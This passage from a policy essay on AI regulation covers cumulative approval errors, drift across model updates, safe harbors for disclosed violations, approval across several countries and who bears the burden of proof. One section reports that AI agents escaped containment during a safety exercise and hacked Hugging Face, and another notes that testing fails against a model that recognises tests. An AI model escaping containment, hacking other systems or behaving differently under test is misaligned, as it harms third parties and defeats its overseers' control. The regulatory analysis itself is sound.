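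To keep the chance of any error across 50 independent approvals down to 5%, the regulator would have to cut the chance of error in each one to about 0.1%. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% can take only about 50% more trials. If a dangerous system fails on average once in 1,000 trials, it has a 1% chance of getting through about 4,600 trials without a failure and a 0.1% chance of getting through about 6,900. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so the extra trials would not help against a model that recognised the tests.

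Small declines can also add up when a regulator approves a series of updates to one system. Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep", and Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and worsens none by more than a set margin.

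One of their examples is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It found 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. If the margin were two percentage points and the regulator compared each update with the previous version, ten updates could each lower the share of blockages found by two points in return for a tiny improvement on clear scans. Every update would pass, but the software would then find only 67% of blockages.

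The regulator could compare each update with the original version instead, so that the rate could never fall below 85%. But if good updates had raised it to 95%, a bad one could bring it back down to 85% and still pass. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, quality regularly drifted downwards under simple policies like these. Policies that limited bad approvals across the whole series controlled the drift, with little effect on the approval of good updates. However, the simulations assumed that patients and data stayed the same. A regulator of general-purpose AI could not rely on that assumption, because people keep finding new uses for the technology.

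A similar drift can happen across a whole industry. Many developers assess a model's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defends this approach because an open model adds little danger if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. That is sensible for a single release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk could rise without anyone noticing. If each new model were 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth would be 6.7 times as risky as the original baseline.

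The remedy is to review cumulative progress against a fixed starting point. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a conference every three years to assess how it is working, though they admit this may be too slow. At their estimated rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. A review every year, or after every ten approvals, would probably work better for AI.

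Reviewers would need to examine the combined effects of approved systems, not just count approvals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of institutions repeatedly relying on similar AI recommendations, which may reinforce the same bias across many cases. A regulator could approve each of those systems correctly and still miss the harm they cause together.

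Cumulative limits can be unfair to whoever comes last. If the regulator has used up its allowance for error on 49 models, it may have to refuse the fiftieth, even if that model is safer than most of the others. It could instead reopen the weakest earlier approvals, though the companies that hold them would object.

### Evidence that could convict the company that supplied it

The attack on Hugging Face began as a safety exercise. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. This kind of hacking is one of the precursor traits in the US bill. A safety exercise could therefore produce the evidence used to prosecute the company that ran it, and a cautious lawyer might recommend running fewer exercises.

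The draft by Scher and colleagues creates the same problem for governments. A country that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to the technical body, which must pass the report to the United States and China. The presumption about the run's aim would then count against the country. By reporting honestly, a government could therefore give others grounds to sanction it. The draft makes force a last resort that must end once the threat is gone, so a country that had stopped the run should be safe from attack. Its leaders might not want to depend on that, however.

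One answer is to limit how the authorities may use evidence that companies hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" for companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. They could get a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. In a similar arrangement, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish the senders unless they involve accidents or crimes.

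Researchers outside the companies need protection too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would not stop a prosecutor from charging a researcher, so legislators would have to provide protection from prosecution.

Giving witnesses immunity can make it very difficult to prosecute them later. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to force people to testify as long as it did not use the testimony, or anything learned from it, against them. If prosecutors later charge such a witness, they have to prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under this kind of immunity during the Iran-Contra affair. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but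 an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

A dishonest company could exploit the same rule by disclosing all its violations before investigators found them. Excluding serious violations from the rule would prevent the worst abuses, but regulators most need to hear about those violations. It might work better to let the regulator use a company's disclosures immediately to halt a model, but bar prosecutors from using them to convict the people who made the disclosures. Prosecutors could still test the model and interview other witnesses.

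### One system under several governments

Countries could reach different conclusions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies' voluntary frameworks already differ in their risk thresholds, in how often they require testing, and in whether they provide for deleting a model's weights or only pausing development. If national laws varied like this, one government could order a company to delete a model while another ordered it to keep the model as evidence.

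Even without such a conflict, the way countries combine their decisions changes the error rates. Suppose ten countries test a model independently, and each has a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of rejecting a safe one. If approval in one country is enough to sell the model in all ten, a dangerous model has about a 40% chance of being sold in all of them. Requiring all ten to approve it creates about the same chance that a safe model is blocked. When anyone can download a model, releasing it in one country in practice releases it everywhere, so the most lenient country's standard applies to all.

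Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, which saves work but can spread one country's mistakes to the others. Aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European officials did their own review before they let it fly again.

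Countries could share evidence and still make their own decisions. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety tests on chemicals if the laboratories followed agreed methods. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Applying this arrangement to AI is an extrapolation, and it would require agreed test methods that AI researchers do not yet have. But it would show whether two governments disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

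A common assessor would give every country the same results. It would also need to know how to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for such abilities as an area of mutual interest, but cautions that methods for making a system more dangerous could be sensitive to share. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this by having the technical body's own staff run the tests. Other countries might get a summary of the results but would not get the model. The drawback is that every country would share any blind spots the assessor had.

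### One burden for everything, or several

Some of these faults would disappear if the same party had the burden of proof for every system. Companies would have less reason to describe a powerful model as something milder, the way supplement makers do with their pills. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should bear the burden because they should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. That argument applies to models of any size.

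Huber also argues against uneven burdens because they can protect old hazards from safer competitors. A company will not submit a new pesticide that needs $20 million of tests if it expects to make only $19 million, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Farmers then keep using the older ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues could have the same effect, because it protects existing large models from new competitors, including safer ones.

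Huber was a strong critic of American regulation and paid less attention to new products that turned out to be dangerous. The example still shows that a heavy burden on new systems leads to more deaths if the old systems are more dangerous.

A uniform duty to prove safety would go too far. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule of this kind "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates risks, including doing nothing. A hospital that cannot use an AI system until someone proves it safe will keep relying on tired doctors, who also make mistakes. But if the burden always fell on the regulator, the problem with superintelligence would be worse, since nobody could prove the danger before it was too late.

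Graded burdens also save money. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that putting the burden on developers is more efficient when they know much more than regulators and the rule covers only a few of them. Both conditions hold for the largest models. If a safety case costs $1 million, requiring one from ten companies would cost $10 million, but requiring one from 10,000 small businesses that adapt existing models would cost $10 billion.

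A law can combine the two approaches by separating the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. It could require every developer above a low threshold to register its model, keep records and run basic tests. Only developers of the most dangerous systems would also have to persuade a regulator that their systems were safe. The burden of persuasion could also increase in small steps with a model's potential harm. A company would then gain less by staying just below a threshold than if a single threshold separated almost no rules from very strict ones.

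A regulator must be careful when varying the burden by a company's place in the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Both can pay to make the product safer, and a safer product brings in more revenue, which they share.

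Suppose revenue equals the product's final safety level, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. If the law requires only the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, the developer does best by adding nothing, because the specialist must then add the whole 0.4 to sell anything. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.2, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

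A rule for both companies avoids this. If the developer has to reach 0.3 and the specialist has to bring the finished product to 0.6, each earns 0.21, more than either earned without regulation. Real companies cannot measure safety on such a simple scale, but the result gives lawmakers a reason to keep some of the burden on the company that trained the model, even when another company sells the product.
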